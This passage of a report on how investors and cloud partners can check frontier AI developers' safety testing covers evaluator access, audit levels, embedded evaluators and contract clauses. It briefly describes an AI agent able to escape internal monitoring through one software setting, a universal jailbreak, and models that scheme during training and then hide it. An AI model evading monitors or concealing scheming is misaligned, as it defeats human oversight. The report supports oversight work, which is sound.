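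Developers can also limit access by time and quantity. OpenAI let Apollo Research read the hidden reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini, for a fixed period and at a restricted rate. An investor may not get the same terms, because Apollo is a specialist evaluator whose findings OpenAI wanted. But the arrangement makes it harder for a developer to claim that there is no safe way to give outsiders access.

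### The case for investor diligence

Tomei and colleagues argue that diligence improves safety because it affects which developers get funding. A developer that expects investors to examine its records has a reason to keep them accurate, and good records should help it raise capital on better terms. They divide diligence into financial, legal, operational, technical and market work. Safety testing falls mainly under the technical and operational parts, which need experts an ordinary deal team may not have.

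They also explain how missing information can distort an investor's attitude to risk. They write the investor's aversion to risk, *λ*, as a function of information asymmetry, *I*:

*λ*(*I*) = *λ*₀ × *e*^(*sI*)

Here *λ*₀ is the investor's risk aversion when it has full information, and *s* determines how it reacts to having less. If *s* is 0.5, one unit of asymmetry makes the investor about 65 per cent more risk-averse. If *s* is −0.5, it makes the investor about 39 per cent less risk-averse. Both values of *s* are hypothetical. The sign matters because an investor who becomes bolder when it knows less, as people may in a boom, will also see less need to ask for test logs.

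Tomei and colleagues' main example is BP, whose Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010 released about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The disaster cost BP $65 billion in clean-up and legal settlements, and the company's market value fell by $105 billion, or 55 per cent. They say that investors then forced BP to disclose its liabilities and risks in full, and that the company began spending $5 billion a year on moving from high-risk oil and gas projects to renewable energy.

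The example shows that investors can obtain information when they insist. But these investors insisted after the spill, when they had already lost more than half their money. Investment in renewable energy also does not show that BP's remaining wells became safer. A stronger case for diligence would be investors finding a fault before an accident and making the company fix it, though such cases are harder to find because nothing dramatic follows.

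Tomei and colleagues quote a definition in which diligence aims to "make the buyer comfortable enough to go through with the deal". With that aim, a deal team that earns its bonus when the investment closes may stop asking questions once it has enough to justify signing. An investor can counter this by having the technical reviewer report to a committee that does not depend on the deal.

### What investors ask now

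In the summer of 2026 Angelo Calvello, a consultant and pension-fund trustee, argued in Institutional Investor that asset owners such as pension funds already know how to handle risks they cannot see. When they lend, they demand audited accounts and contract terms that define a default. When they invest with a manager who trades using a computer model, they examine stress tests and how the model can be shut down. He thinks few of them ask anything comparable about advanced AI.

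He thinks part of the reason is that investors confuse two subjects. Their "responsible AI" programmes cover bias, privacy, explainability and jobs. The risk that a model might act in ways its developer neither intended nor noticed is separate, and most investors do not ask about it when reviewing their portfolios. He points to the three organisations that Anthropic's models breached during tests, two of which did not know until Anthropic told them. If the people running the tests missed the breaches at the time, an outside investor would have been unlikely to detect them.

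Calvello suggests that asset owners put these questions to the private-equity firms that manage their money, about any company with advanced AI in its core product:

- What are the controls, and who outside the company can verify that they work?
- How would the fund learn that a control had failed, and how quickly?
- Who is accountable, and what would the fund owe or lose if the system harmed a third party?
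- Does anyone have defined authority to halt deployment, and has that person ever used it?
- Does the company follow or draw on an existing preparedness framework, even one written elsewhere?

These questions suit a pension fund well because they require no technical training and the fund's manager must pass them on. A direct investor can ask the developer the same questions, but should request a document to support each answer. Minutes from release meetings can show whether anyone has ever halted a deployment, and incident records can show how long a failure went unnoticed.

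Calvello argues that failing to ask may breach a trustee's legal duty of care, but he cites no ruling on AI. He acknowledges that his comparison with lending is limited, because safety testing has no equivalent of a borrower's audited accounts.

UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework*, a 2026 checklist from the University of Tennessee, is one example of a careful set of questions, though one checklist is not evidence of what most investors ask. It covers whether people are secretly doing the work that a company credits to AI, how often the product makes errors, whether the company can produce a system card, past security incidents, and attacks that hide instructions in a document. It has no question about weapons, sabotage or models that recognise when they are being tested. The omission is understandable because the checklist is for AI companies of all kinds, many of which build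 on somebody else's model. But an investor who used it unchanged for a leading developer would miss the largest dangers.

### Testing through ordinary access

Any funder can buy access to a released model and test it. In its checklist, UT Ventures tells investors to demand a live demonstration with inputs the company's team has never seen. A funder testing a model should likewise write new tasks, because published ones may have been in the model's training data.

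Ordinary access is good for checking specific claims about the product on sale. Suppose a developer reports that hidden malicious instructions succeed in 2 per cent of cases. A funder runs 500 independent cases under the reported conditions and sees 25 successes. If the true rate were 2 per cent, it should expect about ten, give or take about three. Thirteen successes would therefore be unremarkable, but 25 is strong evidence that something differs. The cause may be innocent, such as a missing safety filter or a different instruction to the model, so the funder would then ask the developer for its exact settings.

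The funder cannot answer other questions by running more test cases. It cannot test models that the developer uses only internally, or find out what happened in training. It usually cannot test a version without safeguards either, so its tests of dangerous abilities mostly measure how well the model refuses. Those results can still contradict a claim that the safeguards are strong.

The developer's terms may prohibit even this much. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers and found that six had terms that ban benchmarking or could be read as banning it. The developer may also mistake requests for dangerous content for misuse and suspend the account. Before starting, a funder should get written permission that names the accounts, the model versions, the kinds of test and the people who may see the results. If a developer advertises its test scores but will not let a prospective investor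 try to repeat them, the investor should give those scores less weight.

### What cloud partners can see

Cloud partners host the models and often have wider rights to information. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what the cloud companies received. The staff removed or disguised many details to protect business secrets, so readers often cannot tell which partnership had which right.

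The staff found that the partnerships gave cloud companies direct access to the specifications of leading models and to the methods used to develop, test and deploy them. At least one agreement gave the cloud partner advance notice of important decisions. At least one let the companies place employees in each other's teams, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. In November 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have the rights, people, computing and data to continue the work.

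An engineer who sits with a developer's staff can learn things about its testing that no system card would contain. But the companies designed these rights for building and selling products, and an engineer sent to make a model run faster may never meet the people who test it for dangerous abilities. A cloud partner that wants safety evidence has to assign someone to collect it. The documents the FTC staff studied run only to September 2024, and the companies have made new deals since then.

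In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud. The partner needs a copy to host, so it has a natural opportunity to test the model before launch. But it also has a reason to hurry, because an extra month of review delays both the developer's launch and the partner's own sales.

Cloud companies also compete with the developers they fund. According to FTC staff, one described its partnership internally as a "bridge" to becoming a significant maker of AI models itself. A developer may reasonably fear that sharing test logs would help a rival, because the logs reveal a model's weak points and how the developer improved it. Developers therefore have good reason to withhold this evidence from cloud companies, even though these funders have the best engineers for reviewing it.

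### The Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) explains that Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release, or before a later deployment in another product. The review included looking for abilities that nobody had yet identified. Microsoft said the companies had used the process on several models, including GPT-4.

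On paper, this arrangement is close to what a cloud partner should want, because the partner took part in the decision before customers could use the model and the companies agreed on the triggers in advance. Microsoft's description does not make clear whether the board could block a release or what happened when the two companies disagreed.

A reported incident suggests that an investor or cloud partner could run its own tests without the developer's agreement. In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on users in India through Bing, without the joint board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an article in the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. The article summarised a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Windows Central reported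 that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected allegations about the events behind Sam Altman's 2023 dismissal as chief executive, but did not make clear whether the denial covered the India test.

The report and Microsoft's statement could both be true, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 for its public release in 2023 after missing the earlier test. If the report is accurate, the funder avoided the safety review and the developer urged caution. A cloud partner also earns money from launches, so its signature on a review is weaker evidence than that of someone with no financial stake in the launch. Anyone relying on a joint board should ask whether a limited trial counts as a deployment, who can stop one, and whether the board records exceptions.

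It is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board still operates. Microsoft gave up a separate source of information in July 2024, when it left its observer's seat on OpenAI's main board while competition authorities were examining the partnership. According to FTC staff, a spokesperson said that Microsoft would continue to receive information and that regular meetings would cover safety and security. An observer cannot vote but usually sees the board's papers. Meetings arranged by the developer are a poor substitute because the developer sets the agenda.

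### Limits set by competition and insider-trading law

US competition law restricts the exchange of information that could help rivals coordinate prices, output or product plans. A cloud partner that makes its own models competes with the developer it funds, and an investor with stakes in two developers could pass information between them. Disclosing only that a model failed a hacking test is unlikely to cause legal trouble, but sharing a test log that reveals the next model's abilities and release date might. The Clayton Act also generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies.

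Companies planning mergers handle the same problem with a "clean team", a small group that reads the rival's confidential files and does no work on competing products. Gomez and colleagues drew on FTC protocols for such teams when they proposed supervised reading rooms. A cloud partner could appoint outside specialists, or employees who agree not to work on its own models for a set period, and share only their conclusions with its product managers.

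Insider-trading law generally bars a funder from trading on material, unpublished information it received under a duty of confidence. If an investor in a listed developer learns in a reading room that a major safety test failed, it may have to keep its shares until the news is public, even if it expects the price to fall. The restriction can also cover other companies' shares. For example, a serious failure at OpenAI could be material to Microsoft.

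A listed developer also has less freedom to answer privately. If it gives material information to selected investors, the SEC's Regulation FD requires it to publish that information too, unless those investors have agreed to keep it confidential. A shareholder can either sign such an agreement and stop trading the developer's shares for a time, or ask only for what the developer will tell everyone and remain free to trade. Large fund managers sometimes have one team receive confidential information and another trade without seeing it. The trading team learns nothing from the review, so the fund gains only if the first team can persuade the developer to fix the problems that team found.

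## Relying on outside evaluators

A published report by an outside evaluator avoids the trading restriction, because everybody receives the findings at once, so shareholders who read them can still sell. It can also be much cheaper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 funders each send a team to review a developer's testing, at $500,000 a team, or $20 million in total. If each team has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a trade secret, the chance of at least one leak is about 33 per cent (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). A single evaluator with deep access might charge $1 million, or $25,000 per funder, and the developer would reveal its secrets only once.

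The funders then have to decide how much to trust the evaluator. In a 1984 paper, the economist Douglas Diamond studied a similar arrangement, in which savers leave a bank to check on borrowers. The savers can trust the bank because it has promised to repay them and will struggle to do so if it checks badly. An outside evaluator usually loses nothing when a developer's shares fall, so funders need other reasons to trust it, such as the access it had and where its money comes from.

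### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, divides audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, the auditor accepts much of what the developer says without checking it. The table gives an example of a conclusion an auditor could reach at each level, along with the paper's rough cost estimates.

| Level | Access | Time and cost | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
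|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Remote testing of several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; written statements from the company | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
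| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to the models' inner workings; samples of training and test logs; records of release decisions; interviews across departments | Months; $1 million or more | The auditor repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for this model | Problems in areas outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that disables the auditor's monitoring; tampered hardware |
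| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records across the company's computing; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and his co-authors considered AAL-1 the best that anyone had achieved by January 2026. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for leading developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought the top two levels might become feasible during 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

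An audit can be right about everything it covered and still mislead a funder about the company. An evaluator might find strong safeguards on a developer's main chatbot but never see that a version customised for one large client has hardly any. Or the developer might protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so a thief could run a stolen copy with no safeguards. The proposal therefore has auditors examine the whole company, including how it uses its computing power and makes decisions.

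Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and co-author, told NPR that results become less certain as an evaluation expands from a model to a system and then to several AI agents working together. UK AISI considers the science too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. A higher assurance level makes it more likely that a developer ran its tests as it claims, but it does not make those tests better at predicting how a model will behave in use. Some of the co-authors also work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, evaluators that would probably gain work if developers adopted the scheme.

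### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models remotely, which reveals little about how a developer uses its models internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the research institute GovAI, describes the first trial of a different approach. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors AI agents working inside the company. METR found that an agent could escape monitoring if somebody changed one software setting, because the monitor covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It also found a bug that left some helper agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours. METR thought some of the weaknesses would have been very hard to find without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

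METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, then spent six days at OpenAI, rather than the two they had planned, investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or directly view data from OpenAI's infrastructure, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

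In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". Within days, GovAI published seven questions that such promises leave unanswered.

| Question | GovAI's recommendation |
|---|---|
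| What do evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the permissions and security controls on those agents, and whether models behave as intended |
| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with the same access as employees who assess similar risks |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously |
| When do they carry out targeted investigations? | After serious incidents or major changes |
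| What terms govern the work? | Terms agreed beforehand on access, security, independence and protection from lawsuits |
| What do they publish? | Detailed reports at least every quarter, from which the developer may remove only sensitive information |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body if the problem remains |

The recommendation that evaluators stay continuously is the most demanding. Developers change their internal systems so often that a finding from spring may be out of date by summer. A developer that decides when to invite evaluators may choose times when it expects good results. But a permanent team costs more, and people who share an office with a developer's staff for years may become reluctant to criticise them. GovAI suggests that colleagues who work elsewhere should periodically review the permanent team's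 findings.

The paper compares embedded evaluators to the US nuclear regulator's resident inspectors, at least two of whom work at each power plant. The inspectors have legal powers and the plant cannot send them away, but a developer that hosts evaluators voluntarily can decline to renew the arrangement.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that is stricter about independence. It sets five conditions:

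- Evaluators control their own reports, have no other significant business with the developer, and accept no payment that depends on what they find.
- Each developer hosts several organisations with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the board.
- Developers do not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such a dispute.
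- Evaluators have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

### The agreements in force by December 2026

By December 2026 OpenAI had signed agreements with four evaluators. Anthropic had given METR access close to an employee's and was working with two other organisations on more limited terms. The table combines the companies' announcements with accounts from Reuters (*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*) and thezvi (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

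| Developer | Evaluator | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Six staff with office space and company hardware; no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Limited access; Anthropic must approve publication |
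| Anthropic | Faculty, owned by Accenture | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Announced in September; access and reporting still under discussion in October |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether anybody would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second, broader study depends on agreement about its scope |
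| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; no publication of results about models used only internally |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Main readers are OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

On this scale, METR's arrangement with Anthropic is closest to AAL-2. It has some features of AAL-3, such as a continuing presence, but AAL-3 would let METR examine any system it chose, whereas the current arrangement excludes model architecture. OpenAI's pilots give evaluators more internal access than AAL-1 normally requires, though each covers a small part of the company for a short time.

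Critics think OpenAI's pilots fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

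Mowshowitz considers the four evaluators good choices but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. That is a serious gap for a funder, because an evaluator may confirm that a test found a problem without learning whether anyone delayed a release because of it. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR had proposed a much wider survey of misbehaviour, but METR will study only a single training run.

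### Testing one claim at a time

Apollo has organised its work around four claims, each of which it will try to confirm or refute:

- Training did not reward models for subverting the controls on them.
- Strong tests and attacks do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while working inside OpenAI.
- If a model did reason its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

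This design suits funders because they can see which claims have evidence behind them and which Apollo could not assess. Some claims are much easier to disprove than to prove. For example, one genuine case of sabotage would refute the claim about internal use, but a search that found no sabotage could not prove it. That search is even weaker evidence if models can hide their reasoning, so a funder should read Apollo's conclusion about detection before relying on the one about internal use.

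Checking the claim about training requires access that evaluators seldom get. Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model are not enough, because a model may show signs of scheming halfway through training and later learn to hide them. OpenAI has therefore agreed to provide versions of the model saved during training, selected training data, and records of how its staff intervened.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may remove confidential material from the reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not remove material simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI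 refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Several refusals on one subject would give a funder good reason to ask its own questions.

### Who decides what the public reads

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October 2026, after promising the evaluators editorial independence. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking to approve the full text of reports, but said it normally redacts confidential information.

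Developers have good reason to keep some information confidential, but readers often need that information. A description of how a developer rewards a model during training could help a rival build a better one, but it could also be the best evidence that the training encourages cheating. Anthropic gives evaluators one of three tiers of access, and only those in the lowest tier need its permission to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and METR is in the highest, so their reports may deserve different amounts of trust even though both work with Anthropic.

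### Who pays the evaluator

An evaluator that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to avoid offending that developer. METR, which runs on donations, took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face attack, but it still depended on OpenAI for access. A developer that disliked a report could offer less access next time.

Anthropic is paying Faculty's parent company, Accenture, directly for Faculty's work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. This relationship appears to breach the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other significant business. Faculty may still do excellent work, but Accenture could lose far more than the fee for one evaluation if it quarrels with Anthropic.

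Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is also questionable. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire reportedly turned down. He thinks Goodfire's assignment at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. Its research may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a funder should probably treat it as engineering help and get an independent opinion elsewhere.

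Evaluators can reduce smaller conflicts of interest themselves. Apollo Research excludes staff from evaluating any organisation in which they have a financial interest. GovAI suggests a waiting period before an evaluator's staff can take a job with a developer they have assessed. Strict rules like these are hard to apply because the field is small and many people with the right skills have worked for a developer.

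### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. A spokesperson said they had violated company policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and feared the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

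No public evidence shows which account is correct, and both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality policy by telling an evaluator something relevant to safety. The effect on other staff matters more to funders than who was right, because employees who are unsure what they may disclose will probably tell evaluators less. A funder can ask OpenAI for its written rules on what staff may tell evaluators, and ask the evaluators whether people became less willing to talk after October.

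### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 80 per cent of developers test soundly and that an evaluator passes 95 per cent of those. How much a pass should reassure a funder then depends on how many unsound developers the evaluator also passes. If it passes 30 per cent of them, the probability that a developer with a pass tests soundly is:

(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30) = 0.76 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 93%

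If the evaluator passes 80 per cent of the unsound developers, the result is:

0.76 ÷ (0.76 + 0.20 × 0.80) = 0.76 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 83%

The funder was already 80 per cent confident, so the lenient evaluator has raised that confidence by less than three percentage points. Even an honest evaluator will pass many unsound developers if it cannot see the relevant records, which is one reason higher assurance levels cost more.

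If two evaluators of the stricter kind both pass a developer, and their mistakes are unrelated, confidence rises to about 98 per cent. It rises much less if both relied on the same summary written by the developer.

### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have a yearly pollution audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial of 473 plants and assigned about half to a new system.

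Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random instead of letting the plants choose, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers remeasured pollution at a random sample of the plants, and in the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the researchers' measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average.

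If 59 per cent of plants broke the limit and auditors reported violations at only 7 per cent of plants, they passed at least 88 per cent of the violators (52 ÷ 59). In the earlier example, a pass from an AI evaluator that lenient would raise the funder's confidence from 80 to only 81 per cent. If the new system cut false passes by 80 per cent, so that about 18 per cent of unsound developers passed, a pass would raise confidence to about 96 per cent.

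The trial's findings do not transfer directly to AI. An engineer can measure a chimney's smoke again to check an audit, but no instrument can show whether a developer tested its models properly. Gujarat's auditors competed for routine work, while the leading AI evaluators are few, mostly non-profit, and care a lot about their reputations with other researchers, so they may be less tempted to please a client. The researchers also made several changes at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from no longer letting plants choose their auditors.

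Repeated measurement is probably the easiest part to copy. Funders could pay a second evaluator to rerun a random sample of the first one's tests, and neither evaluator would know in advance which tests were in the sample. A small levy on each investment could finance a shared fund to pay both evaluators. The fund would have to choose them without the developer's approval, but so far developers have decided which evaluators get access.

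### Laws that call for audits

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside audits. Its SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, which requires it to publish a safety framework, among other duties. A developer with an undemanding framework might therefore pass, so a funder would still have to judge the framework.

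In September 2026, California passed SB 813, which lets evaluators apply for official recognition as independent verification organisations. Applicants must show the state that they have expertise, independence and documented methods, and they have until 2028 to obtain recognition. The law does not require developers to use recognised organisations. A companion bill, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe these laws and a pilot in Connecticut, where the state can select up to five such organisations.

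Two federal proposals would go further, though neither is law. A discussion draft from June 2026 would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, license organisations to assess the most advanced models. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require a licensed verifier to assess large developers every six months. Licensing could stop developers from hiring unqualified evaluators, but they might still choose the most lenient qualified one unless somebody else chose for them.

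For now, the main national commitment is a voluntary accord that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. They pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI has said its pilots support this commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Because the accord is voluntary, a funder that wants to hold a developer to the pledge should put it in a contract.

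### Before relying on a report

A good report should state its scope before its findings and name the systems the evaluator did not examine. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should not carry over to uses the evaluator did not assess. A report on a model's hacking ability therefore cannot support a claim that the whole company is safe.

Even a successful test may not cover the version that is released. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, UK AISI spent six hours attacking its safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around them for many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) explains that AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Outsiders therefore had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. A funder should look for an explicit statement that the evaluator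 tested the released version with its final safeguards.

A report should also list what the evaluator requested and did not receive, with the developer's reasons. Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good explanation, as financial auditors already do. If a report has no such list, the funder can ask the evaluator whether the developer refused anything.

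Editorial control is harder to judge from the finished text. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove any unpublished information except an agreed description of the scope and terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026 and covering four developers, did not mark every place where it had left out supporting context. The most useful disclosure is who had the final say and whether any removed passage would have changed the conclusions. The report should also disclose who paid, whether payment depended on the result, and what other business the evaluator does with the developer.

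Finally, a funder should check whether it could sue if the evaluator was careless. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), investors in a computer company that went bankrupt sued the accountants who had approved its books. California's Supreme Court held that an auditor generally owes a duty of care only to its client, but that others can sue over a negligent misstatement if the auditor meant its report to influence their particular transaction. A report published for the general public would probably not meet that test. To be able to sue, the funder would need a signed letter from the evaluator accepting that the funder may rely on the report, and a small non-profit might well refuse.

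## Putting safety testing into financing and cloud contracts

A funder that cannot sue a careless evaluator may still be able to hold the developer to a contract. The contract can require the developer to test its models, report incidents and wait for an outside report before release, and it can set a penalty for failing to do so. Such terms seem to be rare. Angelo Calvello wrote in Institutional Investor that no standard covenant, or contractual promise, applies when an AI system does something its developers did not intend. Yet some of the largest funders have few other ways to get information. Amazon, for example, has no votes, board seat or observer at Anthropic, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

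### What a court can check

If a developer promises that "the model is safe" and the funder later sues, the judge would have to decide which uses the promise covered and how many failures it allowed, then choose between experts who disagree about the tests. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol changed greatly depending on the scoring rule, and a court is no better able than METR to choose the rule.

A promise that a named evaluator delivered a report on a particular version before release is much easier to enforce, because a judge needs to establish only whether that happened. Emails can prove the dates. A hash of the model's files, like the code that Replicate attaches to each deployment, can identify the version.

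Economists distinguish between facts the parties to a contract can observe and facts they can also prove to a court. Oliver Hart and John Moore built a model around this distinction in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988). A buyer and a seller sign a contract before they know what the product will be worth or what it will cost to make. Both learn these figures later but cannot prove them to an outsider, so the price can depend only on what a court can see, such as whether delivery took place. The parties then renegotiate once they know more. Because each expects to share the gains from its earlier effort with the other, both put in too little.

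A developer and its funder may know that a test was poor but be unable to prove it in court. The contract therefore has to reward something they can prove, such as the delivery of an evaluator's report, which gives the developer a reason to focus on getting the report rather than on testing well.

Courts sometimes enforce vague terms. In 2017 the healthcare company Fresenius agreed to buy Akorn, a maker of generic drugs, for about $4.3 billion, then discovered that much of Akorn's laboratory data was unreliable. A Delaware court let Fresenius abandon the purchase in 2018 because Akorn's statements about its regulatory compliance were false and the consequences amounted to a "material adverse effect". The court estimated the damage at about $900 million, or 21 per cent of Akorn's value.

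This is an encouraging precedent for funders because bad testing was central to the case. But the court could compare Akorn's laboratories with detailed federal rules on drug data, and AI safety testing has no equivalent rules. The size of the loss is also an obstacle. The court did not treat 21 per cent as a fixed threshold, but the same share of a company worth $2 trillion would be $420 billion. Funders concerned about smaller defects need contract terms that do not require such a large loss.

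### Eight terms and how a developer could get round them

The clauses below are samples that a lawyer would have to adapt. In them, a "Covered Model" is any model trained with more than an agreed amount of computing power, and a "Listed Evaluator" is an evaluator that both parties named at signing.

| Term | Sample clause | Trigger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation (a statement of fact) | Schedule A lists every test of hacking or biological ability that the Developer began on Model X, including discarded runs, with the results. | The list was wrong or incomplete at signing | The funder can refuse to pay or claim damages |
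| Covenant to test | The Developer will not release a Covered Model until a Listed Evaluator has delivered a report on the exact version it will release. | Release without the report | Damages, or a court order stopping the release |
| Information right | The Developer will send the Funder a written account of any Safety Incident within two business days of any employee recording it. | An entry in the incident log | If the notice is late, the funder can inspect the records at the developer's expense |
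| Audit right | Once a year, and after any Safety Incident, an auditor whom the Funder appoints may inspect the test records of any Covered Model. | A request or an incident | If the developer refuses, the funder can stop further payments or seek a court order |
| Tranche (an instalment with a condition) | The Funder will pay the second instalment when a Listed Evaluator delivers its report on Model X and answers yes to each question in Schedule B. | Delivery of the report with those answers | The funder keeps its money until then |
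| Suspension right | The Cloud Partner may stop hosting or reselling a model once a Listed Evaluator gives written notice that its safeguards have failed. | The evaluator's notice | Suspension until the evaluator confirms a repair |
| Insurance requirement | The Developer will hold $500 million of liability cover, from an insurer it does not own, for harm its models cause, including by acting without instructions. | The cover lapses or narrows | The funder can buy cover and charge the developer |
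| Default | A default occurs if the Developer breaks its covenant to test and does not withdraw the model within five business days. | A breach that continues past the deadline | A lender can raise the interest rate or demand repayment |

A developer could leave a test with bad results off the list in its representation by calling the test "exploratory research" or having a contractor run it. Its lawyers may also ask to add "to the Developer's knowledge", which protects a company whose managers avoided finding out. The funder should define a test by what the tester did, whatever the developer called it, and include tests run by contractors.

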